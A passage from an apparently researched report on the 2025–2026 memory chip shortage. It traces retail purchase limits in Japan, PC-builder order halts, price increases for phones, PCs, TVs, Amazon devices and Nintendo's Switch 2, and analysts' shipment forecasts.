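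Reuters described the Akihabara limits as a way to curb hoarding. A person who bought eight 32GB kits at the mid-October price and resold them at the early-December price would have made ¥240,000 before costs, so a small-time reseller could profit even within Ark's limit. In Beijing, a trader told Reuters that she had stored 20,000 units of DDR4 in the hope that prices would rise further. Japanese shops disliked resellers before the shortage. Tsukumo had already said in its December 2024 flyer that it would not sell to them.

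Shops also couldn't count on replacing what they sold. Tsukumo eX. called cards with a lot of memory "very difficult to procure" and did not know whether another delivery would come. Zuhair reported in *Finding a High-VRAM GPU Is Getting Much Harder* that the graphics-card limit was meant to share out the remaining stock equally. Without a limit, the first few people in the queue could buy everything and leave nothing for the shop's regular customers.

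Besides fairness, shops probably wanted to protect their sales of other parts. A customer who can't get memory has no use for a new processor, motherboard or case, so a shop that runs out of memory loses those sales too. This would explain why PC Ones kept certain memory for people buying something else with it, and why another shop relaxed its limits for anyone buying a complete PC. In BCN's data, sales of processors, motherboards and graphics cards for home-built PCs fell by about 40% in half a year as memory and SSD prices rose.

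A year later, Ark was still using extra memory to promote whole computers. 秋葉原PLUS's *アーク オリジナルBTOブランドarkhive（アークハイブ）6周年記念 感謝祭を開催！* (2026) reported that Ark was doubling the memory in certain high-end PCs at no extra charge from 6 November to 1 December 2026. Evidently Ark had spare memory for its most expensive machines, though it may still have been limiting sales of separate kits.

### PC builders stop taking orders

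In December 2025, at least three Japanese companies that build PCs to order stopped accepting some or all orders. This is better evidence about the supply of finished computers than limits on parts, which are weak evidence of it.

Mouse Computer, a Tokyo company that sells gaming, office and workstation PCs, got the most attention. According to FRIDAY DIGITAL's *PC Maker Urges Consumers to Buy Now Amid AI-Driven Component Shortages*, the company's 10 December post on X urged anyone considering a PC to buy as soon as possible and ended "If you're buying, now is the time!!" On 16 December, the company said that orders had far exceeded its expectations, its factory was congested and short of parts, and prices would change from January. On 19 December, it warned that its advice counters were crowded and some products had no shipping date. On 23 December, it stopped selling many of its PCs until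 4 January.

Reports differ on how much Mouse Computer stopped selling. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese shops halt desktop PC orders until 2026 as memory shortage intensifies* (2025) listed three brands, NEXTGEAR, G TUNE and DAIV. TechRadar's *Too busy even for Santa* added the main Mouse brand and the company's own shops, and described the halt as covering all its PCs. Neither mentioned MousePro, the company's brand for business customers. The company also cancelled its New Year sale.

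Mouse Computer had helped to create the rush, because its appeal and its notice of January price changes both gave people a reason to order at once. Some of the orders that overwhelmed the factory must have come from people who would otherwise have bought a PC in the spring. The halt is therefore good evidence that the company couldn't build PCs as fast as customers ordered them that month. Mouse Computer blamed both missing memory and a queue at the factory, but the halt doesn't show how much each contributed.

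The halt was short. The company planned to resume sales gradually from 5 January, and two days later it launched a business laptop on its website and in its shops, according to Mouse Computer (2026). The cheapest version cost ¥164,780 and had 8GB of memory and a 256GB SSD.

Sycom, another builder, closed its online order page from 16 to 19 December and warned of longer delivery times when it reopened. Tsukumo stopped taking orders for its own PC brands, G-Gear and eX.computer, at the end of the year.

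Build-to-order companies were vulnerable because they agree a price with the customer before assembling the machine, when they may still have to buy some of the parts. A company that bases its price on a ¥30,000 memory kit and then has to pay ¥40,000 loses ¥10,000 on that part. Suppliers were unwilling to take on this risk. A sales manager at a parts trader in Shenzhen told Reuters that distributors' quotes, which used to last a month, now expired within a day and sometimes within an hour. Large PC makers had more protection. Tsukasa Tokuhira, a Japanese specialist in home electronics, told FRIDAY DIGITAL that they had obtained the parts for their December computers by October.

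Shops could still sell PCs from large brands while Mouse Computer and its rivals caught up with their orders, so the halts don't show that Japan was running out of computers.

### Stock in American shops

American shoppers faced higher prices but fewer purchase limits. PC Gamer found that Newegg and Amazon still appeared to have plenty of DDR5 kits when PC Ones announced its restrictions in November 2025. It suggested that changes in chip production might reach Japanese shops sooner because they are closer to the factories, and that similar shortages could follow in America and Europe. Proximity may have played a part, but shipping times alone can't explain much of a difference that lasted for months.

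The closest American parallel to the rule at PC Ones was at Framework, which makes laptops that owners can repair and upgrade. Tom's Hardware reported that Framework had stopped selling memory modules separately by late December.

Early on 1 January 2026, the US website of Corsair, an American company that sells memory and other PC parts, showed the wrong price and stock level for a memory kit it no longer made. Thousands of orders arrived within hours, and Corsair began cancelling them the next day, according to its *Statement Regarding Recent Pricing and Inventory Issues* (2026). It first sent customers a 15% discount coupon with the wrong expiry date, then replaced it with one for 40% off any memory kit in stock. Because Corsair made this offer to thousands of people, it very probably had not run out of memory. Customers could still buy a kit, but without the coupon they would have had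 to pay the new price.

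## Price rises announced for phones, PCs, TVs and home equipment

Prices rose later for finished devices than for memory kits. Phone brands in India began raising prices in November 2025, but Apple did not raise Mac prices until June 2026, and Amazon did not raise its prices until August. Some televisions cost no more in September 2026 than their predecessors had a year earlier.

Most of the evidence comes from list prices, which manufacturers publish. These are a good record of what a company decided to charge and when, but a poorer guide to what people paid, because shops offer discounts and this year's model may have different parts from last year's.

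### Phones

Xiaomi had to defend its prices as early as October 2025, when its new Redmi K90 phones disappointed Chinese customers. Its president, Lu Weibing, wrote on the social network Weibo that memory costs had risen much more than expected, according to heise online's *Xiaomi CEO*. Wccftech's *Xiaomi Secures Memory Supply For The Entire 2026* reported that the company then cut the price of the version with 12GB of DRAM and 512GB of storage by 300 yuan (about $42), and that it had a memory supply agreement for all of 2026. Even with that agreement, Xiaomi warned in November of "a sizeable rise in product retail prices", according to The Standard's *Xiaomi warns of higher smartphone prices due to surging memory chip costs*.

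Francis Wong, chief marketing officer of Realme India, said in Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025) that memory costs could force Realme to raise its phone prices by 20–30% by June 2026. Kailash Lakhyani, who heads the All India Mobile Retailers Association, said that brands had already begun raising prices after the Hindu festival of Diwali in October 2025. Outlook Business' *'AI Tax' to Further Squeeze India’s Price-Sensitive Smartphone Buyers* (2025) named Vivo, Oppo, Xiaomi and Realme among these brands.

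Some Android makers raised prices by 10–20% across parts of their ranges in January 2026, according to Yang Wang, an analyst quoted in Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone Shipments in 2026 to See Sharpest Decline on Record* (2026). Another Counterpoint report from around the same time, published in EMSNow's *Smartphone Sales Decline in February as Brands Raise Prices* (2026), put the increases so far at 5–10%. Both figures could be right if Wang was describing the brands that had raised prices the most. News stories that give 10–20% as the general rise in phone prices that month overstate it.

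#### Samsung's cheap phones and its flagships

Samsung raised the prices of its cheap phones in India much more steeply than those of its flagships in the United States. *India Smartphone Price Hike Tracker* (Sha, 2026) recorded increases in January and March. By May the price of the Galaxy F06 had risen 44%, from ₹7,999 to ₹11,499, while that of the mid-range Galaxy A56 had risen only 5%.

Samsung launched its flagship Galaxy S26 phones on 25 February, US time. The cheapest cost $899, compared with $799 for the cheapest S25, but Samsung had dropped the 128GB version. Android Authority pointed out that the 256GB version cost about $40 more than the year before, a rise of 4.7%. The S26 Plus went up by 10%, to $1,099, and in South Korea the base model's price rose by 8.6%, according to The Financial Express' *Samsung unveils Galaxy S26, lifts prices in key markets*.

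The S26 Ultra still started at $1,299, but Samsung raised the prices of the versions with more storage, as Farooqui (2026) noted on launch day in *Samsung snuck in a Galaxy S26 Ultra price hike*. Drew Blackard, a senior vice president at Samsung America, defended the higher prices by pointing to several years of upgrades. "We've been able to maintain prices for a pretty long time," he told Tom's Guide. Its article, *Samsung on Galaxy S26 and Galaxy S26 Plus $100 price hike*, reported that Samsung partly blamed the memory shortage.

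#### Repeated increases in China

Oppo raised prices in China in March, and Xiaomi raised the prices of three Redmi phones on 11 April. CnTechPost's *Xiaomi raises some smartphone prices as memory chip costs surge* (2026) noted that Lenovo and Vivo had also raised prices before Xiaomi did. The Redmi K90 Pro Max went from 3,999 to 4,199 yuan, a rise of 5%. Xiaomi blamed the "continued sharp rise" in the cost of components, especially memory, according to Gizmochina's *Xiaomi hikes Redmi K90 Pro Max, Redmi Turbo 5 series price* (2026).

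In the summer Xiaomi raised prices by 300–500 yuan on several flagship phones and generally by 300 yuan on its Redmi K90 and Turbo 5 phones. A shop clerk quoted in The Standard's *Xiaomi raises prices on multiple flagship phone models* called it the third round of price rises that year, though Notebookcheck counted it as the second. Android Authority reported that Xiaomi also raised prices in Japan in August, by around 25% for some models.

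These increases covered only part of the extra cost. Lu said in April that memory prices had risen nearly fourfold in a year, adding about 1,500 yuan to the cost of a phone with 12GB of DRAM and 512GB of storage. The April and summer increases on the K90 Pro Max came to 500 yuan, a third of that. Buyers were paying more than a third, because the October 2025 launch price already included some of the higher cost. But memory prices kept rising after April, and Xiaomi must still have been absorbing a good deal of the extra cost.

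On 1 September Huawei raised the price of its Mate 80 phones by 800 yuan and the Pro models by 1,000 yuan, according to *Huawei, Xiaomi and Honor raise smartphone prices as memory costs surge* (Hou, 2026). Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, had said in August that manufacturers might need to raise prices widely to avoid selling phones at a loss. By then Realme had paused new products in China to concentrate on other countries.

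#### Did Realme's prices rise by 20–30%?

Wong's prediction was correct on average, with the average increase near the bottom of his range, but it was a poor guide to the price of any particular phone. Sha listed old and new Indian prices for 16 Realme models in May 2026, which show an average increase of 21%. My Mobile India's *Realme Hikes Prices of Realme C71 4G and Realme C85 5G* (2026) reported that Realme added another ₹1,000 to two of these models on 1 June, which brings the average to about 22%.

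| Increase by 1 June 2026 | Number of Realme models |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 10 |
| 20–30% | 1 |
| Over 30% | 5 |

The C71, a basic 4G phone, had the largest increase. Realme launched it at ₹7,699 in July 2025, according to 91mobiles' *Realme hikes prices for six phones in India* (2026), and charged ₹12,999 eleven months later, 69% more. Several models with small increases were newer, so their launch prices probably already reflected expensive memory. The list also leaves out any phone whose price didn't change, so the average increase across Realme's whole range was lower than the average for the list.

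Other Indian figures are lower because they cover different periods and phones. The research firm Techarc followed 165 phones that 22 brands had launched in 2025 and found that their prices rose by an average of 7.9% between January and May 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Buying smartphones just got costlier* (2026). This excludes the increases of November and December 2025. TelecomLead's *India Smartphone Market Q1 2026* (2026) gave an average rise of 15% for the first quarter, but only for a group of more than 80 models.

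#### Phone prices by September

Counterpoint Research tracked more than 4,000 phones worldwide for *Global Existing Smartphone Prices Climb About 15% in 2026*, published on 3 September 2026. Prices of phones already on sale rose by an average of 21% in India, 10% in China, 7% in Europe and 5% in the United States. New phones cost 25% more than the equivalent models of the year before.

It is unclear whether the worldwide average rise of 15% covers every model or only the little over 40% that went up in price. If it covers every model, the phones that went up rose by about 37% on average. If it covers only those phones, the average rise for the whole market was closer to 6%. The individual examples fit a figure between these two readings.

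Apple had not raised any iPhone prices by then. Six days later it announced the iPhone 18 Pro at $1,199 and the Pro Max at $1,299, each $100 more than its predecessor. IDC (2026) had expected an increase of at least $150. Prices rose much more for models with more storage. The 1TB Pro Max went from $1,599 to $1,899, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro's $100 Price Increase is Actually $300* (2026), and the 2TB version cost $500 more than before. Counterpoint had estimated that the parts of the 1TB model would cost nearly $300 more, so Apple passed on roughly the whole cost increase to buyers of that model.

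### PCs and tablets

PC makers mostly announced percentage increases rather than new prices, which makes the increases harder to check. Jeffrey Clarke of Dell told investors in late November 2025 that PC customers would almost certainly pay more, according to Macao News' *The global memory crunch will usher in higher prices*. HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, said the same month that his company would raise prices because of memory costs. In December, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, announced increases in a blog post and called the cost surge "painful", according to LexisNexis (2026).

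That month, TrendForce reported that Dell would raise prices by 10–15% within weeks and that Lenovo had told customers its current prices would expire on 1 January 2026, according to The FPS Review's *Industry-Wide Price Hikes Expected in 2026* (2025). Dell did raise prices, adding $130 to $230 to the prices of several business laptops and desktops with 32GB of memory, according to Invezz's *How are PC, smartphone makers handling memory chip shortage?*

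Electronic Specifier's *Could this be the most expensive year for consumer electronics?* (2026) listed Lenovo, Dell, HP, Acer and Asus as having confirmed increases of 15–20%. The article gives no models or dates, so the figure is best read as what the companies told business customers. Asus had said only that it would adjust its prices as needed. Some manufacturers were delaying increases on consumer PCs to stay competitive, according to Invezz. In May, Dell launched a new XPS 13 laptop at $699.

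#### Apple's increases in June

On 25 June Apple raised the prices of its MacBooks and iPads, effective immediately. The company said, "We have never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly" (Nellis and Soni, *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket*). The entry-level MacBook Neo, launched in March, went from $599 to $699. The MacBook Pro with 1TB of storage rose by $300. The iPad Pro went from $999 to $1,199 (Fortune, 2026).

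The increases ranged from $100 to $300, and the iPad Air had the largest in percentage terms, at 25%. Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* later described the change as $200 across the board, but only some models, including the MacBook Air, rose by that amount.

Apple had said in April that existing stocks had protected its profits, but that higher memory costs would begin to affect them by the end of June, when it raised prices. Marketing may also have influenced the date. Nabila Popal, an analyst at IDC, thought it shrewd to announce the increases before the autumn iPhone launch, so that they wouldn't dominate the headlines then. Fortune (2026) noted that other shops were slower than Apple to change their prices, so some customers could still buy at the old price for a while.

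Small PC assemblers had no such stocks to draw on. In July, Cai, a trader in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market, said that sellers there were raising prices significantly and that only customers who urgently needed a computer were paying the higher prices (Deng, 2026, *In China's electronics hub, a memory chip crisis is hitting consumers hard*).

### Televisions

Samsung's warnings at CES and the headlines that followed led many people to expect televisions to become more expensive in the spring. Tom's Guide's *The RAM crisis came for computers first* (2026) said the only question was how much prices would rise. Hisense's spokesman, Kenneth Hong, was calmer, saying that memory had put pressure on the company's supply chain but had not materially affected its delivery plans.

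LG then launched its 2026 OLED televisions at the previous year's prices. The C6 and G6 cost the same as the C5 and G5 had at launch in every size except the 83-inch C6, which was $100 cheaper, according to Tom's Guide's *The LG C6 and G6 OLED TVs are coming this month* (2026). TechRadar's *Samsung has revealed the prices of its 2026 OLED TVs* reported that Samsung's British prices for these sets were very similar to LG's. *Samsung announces 2026 Frame TVs*, a machine-written summary of the launch, gives the new Frame Pro a lower price than the 2025 model, but this is weak evidence without the original announcement.

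Discounts matter more than list prices for televisions, and LG's discounts did not shrink either. Best Buy sold the 65-inch C6, listed at $2,699.99, for $1,499.99 in its Labor Day sale in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *RAMageddon could send TV prices soaring* (2026). The 65-inch C5 had launched at $2,700 and fallen to $1,500 a year earlier, in September 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *I would not buy the LG C6 OLED yet* (2026).

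Televisions contain so little memory that stable prices are not surprising. But OLED sets are expensive, and LG's prices for them don't show what happened to the prices of cheap televisions, whose makers have thinner margins.

### Streaming devices, routers and speakers

Amazon raised prices across much of its hardware range overnight on 21 August 2026, without an announcement. Herrera (2026) compared the old and new prices in *Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight*. A spokeswoman told him that Amazon had acted "after absorbing these increases for as long as we could". Roku, which makes rival streaming devices, had raised its prices four weeks earlier for the same reason, according to The Next Web's *Amazon raised its device prices by up to 60% overnight*.

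Amazon raised the price of the Echo Dot, a small speaker, from $49.99 to $79.99, and that of its cheapest Fire TV Stick from $34.99 to $39.99. Memory costs alone are unlikely to explain why the speaker's price rose so much more. At Counterpoint's blended price for the summer of 2026, a gigabyte of DRAM cost about $15, roughly $13 more than before the shortage. The $5 increase on the streaming stick would cover that added cost for less than half a gigabyte, while the $30 increase on the speaker would cover it for more than two. A small speaker probably doesn't contain several times as much memory as a device that plays video. Amazon may have been losing more money on the Echo Dot, or may have thought its buyers would tolerate a larger increase.

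Both Eero router systems that Herrera checked went up by 14%, while Amazon's Ring products stayed at the same price. Amazon was also adding to the shortage by buying memory for data centres, which made up most of its planned investment for the year. It had just raised the total from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory cost more.

#### Set-top boxes

The best evidence of price rises for set-top boxes comes from those sold directly to consumers. Amazon's Fire TV Cube rose from $139.99 to $199.99, TechSpot reported, and Apple raised the price of its Apple TV box in June. Cable and internet companies typically rent boxes to subscribers or include them in a package, so subscribers may never see a separate price for a more expensive box. An operator can instead raise its monthly fee, keep old boxes in use for longer or accept less profit. Counterpoint warned about supply and cost, saying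 telecoms companies would struggle to get boxes, but there is no comparable public record of what subscribers then paid.

### How long higher chip prices took to reach buyers

The table measures each delay from August 2025. Memory prices had been rising steadily since that month, according to a document that phone makers shared with Indian retailers, as reported by LexisNexis. The brokerage CLSA used the same starting month in The Free Press Journal's *Indian Smartphone Volumes May See Headwinds From Global RAM Prices* (2026). The steepest increases in contract prices began in October, and counting from then would make every delay two months shorter.

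| Product | Date of new price | Old price | New price | Change | Months after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S26, 256GB | February 2026 | $860 | $900 | +4.7% | 6 |
| Galaxy S26 Plus, 256GB | February 2026 | $1,000 | $1,100 | +10% | 6 |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, cheapest version | February 2026 | $1,299 | $1,299 | None | – |
| LG OLED TV, 65-inch C series | March 2026 | $2,700 | $2,700 | None | – |
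| Redmi K90 Pro Max, 256GB, China | April 2026 | 3,999 yuan | 4,199 yuan | +5% | 8 |
| Realme C71, India | June 2026, after earlier rises | ₹7,699 | ₹12,999 | +69% | 10 |
| MacBook Neo | June 2026 | $599 | $699 | +17% | 10 |
| MacBook Air, 512GB | June 2026 | $1,099 | $1,299 | +18% | 10 |
| MacBook Pro, 1TB | June 2026 | $1,699 | $1,999 | +18% | 10 |
| iPad Air, 128GB | June 2026 | $599 | $749 | +25% | 10 |
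| iPad Pro, 256GB | June 2026 | $999 | $1,199 | +20% | 10 |
| Echo Dot | August 2026 | $50 | $80 | +60% | 12 |
| Kindle, 16GB | August 2026 | $110 | $150 | +36% | 12 |
| Fire TV Stick HD | August 2026 | $35 | $40 | +14% | 12 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | August 2026 | $60 | $85 | +42% | 12 |
| Fire TV Cube | August 2026 | $140 | $200 | +43% | 12 |
| Eero 7 | August 2026 | $350 | $400 | +14% | 12 |
| iPhone Pro Max, cheapest version | September 2026 | $1,199 | $1,299 | +8% | 13 |
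| iPhone Pro Max, 1TB | September 2026 | $1,599 | $1,899 | +19% | 13 |

The first increases came sooner than most of these. Indian phone brands raised prices after about three months, Raspberry Pi after four and Lenovo after about five. Delays therefore typically ranged from three months to a year, depending mainly on the company.

Stocks of memory and finished devices explain part of this. Asus's four-month supply of memory, for example, would have lasted until about March. Phone brands in India sent extra stock to shops in early 2026 before their costs rose further, according to IDC's *Why India’s Smartphone Market Declined 4.1% in Q1 2026* (2026). Counterpoint saw manufacturers clearing phones they had built before the shock, according to ICTbusiness' *2026 Smartphone Shipments to Post Worst Annual Decline on Record* (2026).

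Long supply agreements and larger profit margins let Apple delay price rises longer than small brands could, but companies also waited for a convenient moment. Raising the price of a phone already on sale annoys customers, but a new model can have a new price, as the S26 did in February and the iPhone in September. LG set its television prices in March, before DRAM prices rose by around another 60% in the second quarter, and new ranges normally reach shops only once a year. The Indian increases began just after Diwali, at the end of the busiest shopping season. Amazon fits this pattern less well, since it raised device prices only weeks before an autumn launch event. It may have preferred, as Apple did, to announce the increases before its new products.

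### What list prices miss

Some buyers paid more even though list prices hadn't changed. In India, Apple withdrew discounts of ₹5,000 to ₹6,000 on the iPhone 15, 16 and 17, according to *Smartphone prices surge across India owing to supply crunch* (2026). EMSNow reported that phone prices in Latin America rose no faster than inflation in early 2026, but that manufacturers, network operators and shops cut their discounts significantly.

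Phone brands in India set a market operating price, the lowest price at which a retailer may sell a phone. This measure comes closer to what people pay, and buyers can't easily avoid an increase in it. In March and April 2026, Realme raised these minimum prices by 3–12% on more than 20 models, and Samsung by 2–25% on more than 15, according to *Oppo and Realme hike prices on over 40 models* (2026).

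Discounts could also bring the price buyers paid below the list price. When Amazon raised its prices, it promised promotions throughout the year. Older models were often cheaper. Consumer Reports found Samsung's Galaxy Watch8 for $300 or less when the new Watch9 started at $380.

List prices also don't reflect changes to the device itself. Counterpoint Research found that phone makers were fitting less storage and simpler cameras, and bringing back 4G models in some price bands. Wong had told Reuters in December that companies might save on cameras, processors or batteries but would have to absorb the whole cost of storage. They ended up saving on storage too. If a $200 phone's storage drops from 128GB to 64GB and its price stays the same, a buyer who still wants 128GB has to choose a more expensive phone.

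## Analysts' forecasts, from Nintendo to PCs, and how they turned out

By December 2025, before most companies had changed their list prices, investors and analysts were estimating what expensive memory would do to device makers. They worried most about Nintendo, which had launched its Switch 2 console only that June at $449.99 in the United States and did not raise the price there until September 2026. Research firms also forecast 2026 shipments and average prices for phones and PCs, and most of the early forecasts were much too mild.

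### Nintendo's bad December

The price of the Switch 2's 12GB memory modules rose 41% in the last quarter of 2025, and the price of its built-in storage rose nearly 8%, according to TrendForce figures in The Edge Singapore. Nintendo's shares fell on seven of the first eight trading days of December, and the company lost roughly $14 billion in market value. Poddar (2025) reported in *Nintendo shares fall as global memory squeeze raises risks for Switch 2* that the shares hit their lowest level since May on 10 December.

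Nintendo later expected to sell 16.5 million Switch 2 consoles in a year. An extra $50 of memory in each would cost it $825 million, and the fall in Nintendo's market value was about 17 times that. Investors must have expected memory to stay expensive for years, feared that a higher price would discourage people from buying the console and its games, or been nervous about an expensive share.

TrendForce expected memory to make up 21–23% of the hardware cost of Nintendo's Switch 2 in 2026, but more than 35% for Sony's and Microsoft's consoles, according to EMSNow's *Memory Price Surge Squeezes Game Console Margins*.

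#### What Goldman Sachs wrote

Reporting from the time suggests that Goldman Sachs saw the December fall in Nintendo's shares as a chance to buy them cheaply, although later accounts said it had flagged the company as an early casualty of the shortage. A ZeroHedge headline about the fall, reposted by 1001rss, ended "Goldman Says Selloff Is Buy-The-Dip Opportunity". The wording is ZeroHedge's, and a headline is weak evidence of what a research note said.

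Goldman's next step fits the headline, though. On 2 February 2026 it kept its buy rating on Nintendo and cut its target price, the level it expected the shares to reach, by 11%, from ¥16,000 to ¥14,200. Goldman evidently thought Nintendo was worth less than before but still more than its current share price.

The "casualty" version may come from another ZeroHedge headline in the same list, which is about the "First Victims" of the memory crunch and doesn't mention Goldman. The company Goldman downgraded in January was Gigabyte, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and PC parts. Goldman cut its rating from buy to neutral because of weaker PC demand and a share price it considered fair.

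#### The "horror show"

Pelham Smithers, a British analyst who specializes in games companies, was far gloomier. At the end of January he said Nintendo faced "an absolute horror show on the cost of building a console" unless memory prices fell sharply, according to *Nintendo Switch 2’s strength threatened by memory 'horror show'*, a Bloomberg story in The Star.

Smithers's argument was about profit margins. Console makers often sell a new machine at around cost and make their money on games. He thought Nintendo was doing this with the Switch 2 and might even be losing money on each one, so it had no hardware profit to give up. Sony had "more leeway" because the PlayStation 5 was an older console that already earned solid margins. Investors could therefore worry more about Nintendo even though memory made up a larger share of Sony's costs.

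In the same story, Nathan Naidu of Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Nintendo might have to raise the Switch 2's price by 15% to offset the cost of memory. He expected the pressure to begin once its stockpile and fixed-price contracts ran out. Nick McKay of Freedom Capital Markets suggested that Nintendo could fit less storage and leave players to buy memory cards, but those were also getting more expensive. A 256GB card for the Switch 2 cost $89.99 on Amazon in December, and Smithers said Nintendo had in effect passed that cost on to players. McKay warned that pricing the console above $500 could be a mistake, but he still recommended Nintendo's shares.

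Few investors were betting on bad results. Short interest, the percentage of tradable shares that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope of a fall, had halved since August to around 1%. Nintendo's shares fell by as much as 11% on 4 February, two days after Goldman's note, according to Bloomberg's *Nintendo Shares Drop 11% After Switch 2 Profit Underwhelms* (2026). The results showed a large fall in profit margins, for which memory prices and American tariffs were both possible causes. Smithers was right about the immediate danger. Goldman's advice did badly in its first week, although analysts usually set target prices for about a year ahead.

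#### The price rises of May 2026

On 8 May Nintendo announced higher prices for the Switch 2 and, in Japan, for the original Switch. Gematsu published the full list, from which these are the main changes:

| Console | Old price | New price | Change | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 2, Japan | ¥49,980 | ¥59,980 | +20% | 25 May 2026 |
| Switch 2, United States | $449.99 | $499.99 | +11% | 1 September 2026 |
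| Switch 2, Canada | C$629.99 | C$679.99 | +8% | 1 September 2026 |
| Switch 2, Europe | €469.99 | €499.99 | +6% | 1 September 2026 |
| Switch OLED, Japan | ¥37,980 | ¥47,980 | +26% | 25 May 2026 |
| Switch Lite, Japan | ¥21,978 | ¥29,980 | +36% | 25 May 2026 |

Nintendo blamed memory prices for the Switch 2 price increase. Its president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said it would be "difficult to maintain business viability" if the company bore the extra cost for long, according to Jiji Press's *Nintendo to Raise Switch 2 Price by 10,000 Yen*.

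Naidu's 15% forecast was too low for Japan and too high everywhere else. The Japanese increase applied only to a version that works only in Japanese and was cheap by international standards. At the November exchange rate of about ¥158 to the dollar, its price rose from $316 to $379, still far below the American price. The price of the multi-language version sold in Japan did not change. In the United States, Nintendo's new price was $499.99, one cent below McKay's $500.

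The American price increase was small compared with the likely rise in costs. If a Switch 2 cost about $450 to build and memory was 22% of that, the memory cost $99. Another doubling of memory prices would add $99, twice the American price increase. Yet Furukawa expected the Switch 2 to be about as profitable as in the previous year, despite lower sales. Nintendo was probably still getting some memory at older prices. In November it told investors it had secured enough memory, according to My Nintendo News' *Nintendo not considering Switch 2 price increase* (2026).

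PlayStation and Xbox prices rose too. Microsoft raised Xbox prices in September 2025, before the steepest increases in memory contract prices, so memory is unlikely to have been the main reason for that rise. Two months later, TrendForce mentioned rumours of another Xbox increase. It also pointed out that console makers normally cut prices as a machine ages, to reach buyers who have been waiting. Expensive memory made those cuts unaffordable, so people who had put off buying a PlayStation 5 or Xbox missed the usual discount even where the price stayed the same.

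#### Fewer consoles, higher profit

Nintendo sold 6.49 million Switch 2 consoles between April and September 2026, 37.4% fewer than a year earlier, but its net profit rose 11% to ¥220.9 billion, according to *Nintendo maintains hardware forecast as Switch 2 sales begin to decline* (Kerr, 2026). Sales of Switch 2 games grew by nearly 19%. The fall in console sales looks worse because the earlier period included the launch rush.

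Nintendo's more recent quarter, from July to September, was weaker. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported that Nintendo sold 2.67 million consoles, down 41%, and that its revenue fell short of analysts' expectations. Operating income fell 16%, according to *Nintendo Reveals Earnings For Second Quarter Of 2026-27 Fiscal Year* (Theriault, 2026). The price rise alone can't explain the drop in sales, because the old price still applied in the United States, Canada and Europe for two of those three months, and buyers there had a reason to buy before it went up.

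Nintendo kept its forecast of 16.5 million consoles for the year to March 2027, which required it to sell about 10 million in the second half. Its earlier figures imply that it sold about 9.5 million in the same period a year earlier, so it was counting on growth of around 5% at a higher price. Furukawa said Nintendo was not considering another increase (Glagowski, 2026, *Nintendo president says company is not considering another Switch 2 price increase*). The "horror show" had not appeared in Nintendo's half-year profit by November, partly because customers were paying more for the console and buying more games.

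### Smartphone forecasts

Research firms repeatedly revised their smartphone forecasts for 2026. On 2 December 2025, IDC expected shipments to fall by 0.9%, according to Reuters. Sixteen days later, it kept that official forecast but published two more pessimistic scenarios. By late February it was forecasting a 12.9% fall, which IDC acknowledged in *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) was worse than its most pessimistic scenario. *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (Lamba, 2026) gives the average price forecast alongside that fall.

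IDC's August figures, a 16.7% fall in shipments and a 27.6% rise in the average price, appear in many articles, but IDC replaced them on 2 December 2026, according to Baburajan's *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (2026). For comparison, the table includes Omdia's forecast, from TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Market to Shrink by 152 mn Units in 2026*, and Counterpoint's, from IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026).

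| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Shipments in 2026 | Average selling price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | IDC | −0.9% | – |
| 18 December 2025 | IDC, moderate scenario | −2.9% | +3–5% |
| 18 December 2025 | IDC, pessimistic scenario | −5.2% | +6–8% |
| Late February 2026 | IDC | −12.9% | +14%, to $523 |
| About May 2026 | IDC | −13.9% | $550 |
| Mid-2026 | Omdia | −12.2% | +21%, to $565 |
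| 26 August 2026 | IDC | −16.7% | +27.6%, to $581 |
| 25 November 2026 | Counterpoint | −13.9% | – |
| 2 December 2026 | IDC | −14.0%, to 1.09 billion | +28.7%, to $586 |

The largest revision came between December and February, when TrendForce also sharply raised its forecast for memory prices. Shipment forecasts depend on assumptions about memory, and those assumptions were out of date within weeks. The actual fall will probably be nearly three times the 5.2% that IDC mistakenly treated as the bad case.

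IDC's August forecast seems to have overstated the fall in smartphone shipments. It predicted a 27.2% drop in the second half of the year. In the third quarter, shipments fell 22%, to 255.3 million, which was still a record drop, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The December estimate is more reliable than the earlier ones because only the last few weeks of the year were left to forecast, and it nearly matches Counterpoint's.

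Phone makers themselves were too hopeful. *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July some told Digitimes the year's decline in shipments might narrow to a single-digit percentage. They could see their own orders, but they also had reason to reassure suppliers and investors.

The expected decline was very uneven. Counterpoint expected Apple's and Samsung's shipments to fall by just 1% each in 2026 and Huawei's to grow by 12%. IDC expected Android shipments as a whole, including Samsung's, to fall by 21.4%, so shipments from many of the other Android brands would have to fall by much more than that.

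Counterpoint expects shipments to fall another 6% in 2027, while IDC expects a 12.6% drop, which would take the total below a billion for the first time since 2012. IDC has reversed its forecast since February, when it expected a small recovery in 2027. Yang Wang of Counterpoint said analysts had thought 2026 would be the bottom of the cycle, but memory supply was tighter than expected.

### PC forecasts and the 245 million question

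In January, Goldman's analysts, led by Allen Chang, also cut their 2026 PC forecast from 3% growth to a 5% fall, to 271 million PCs. They cited rising memory prices, fewer replacements now that Microsoft had ended support for Windows 10, and sales that buyers had brought forward into late 2025. They expected gaming PCs to fall slightly more, by 7%.

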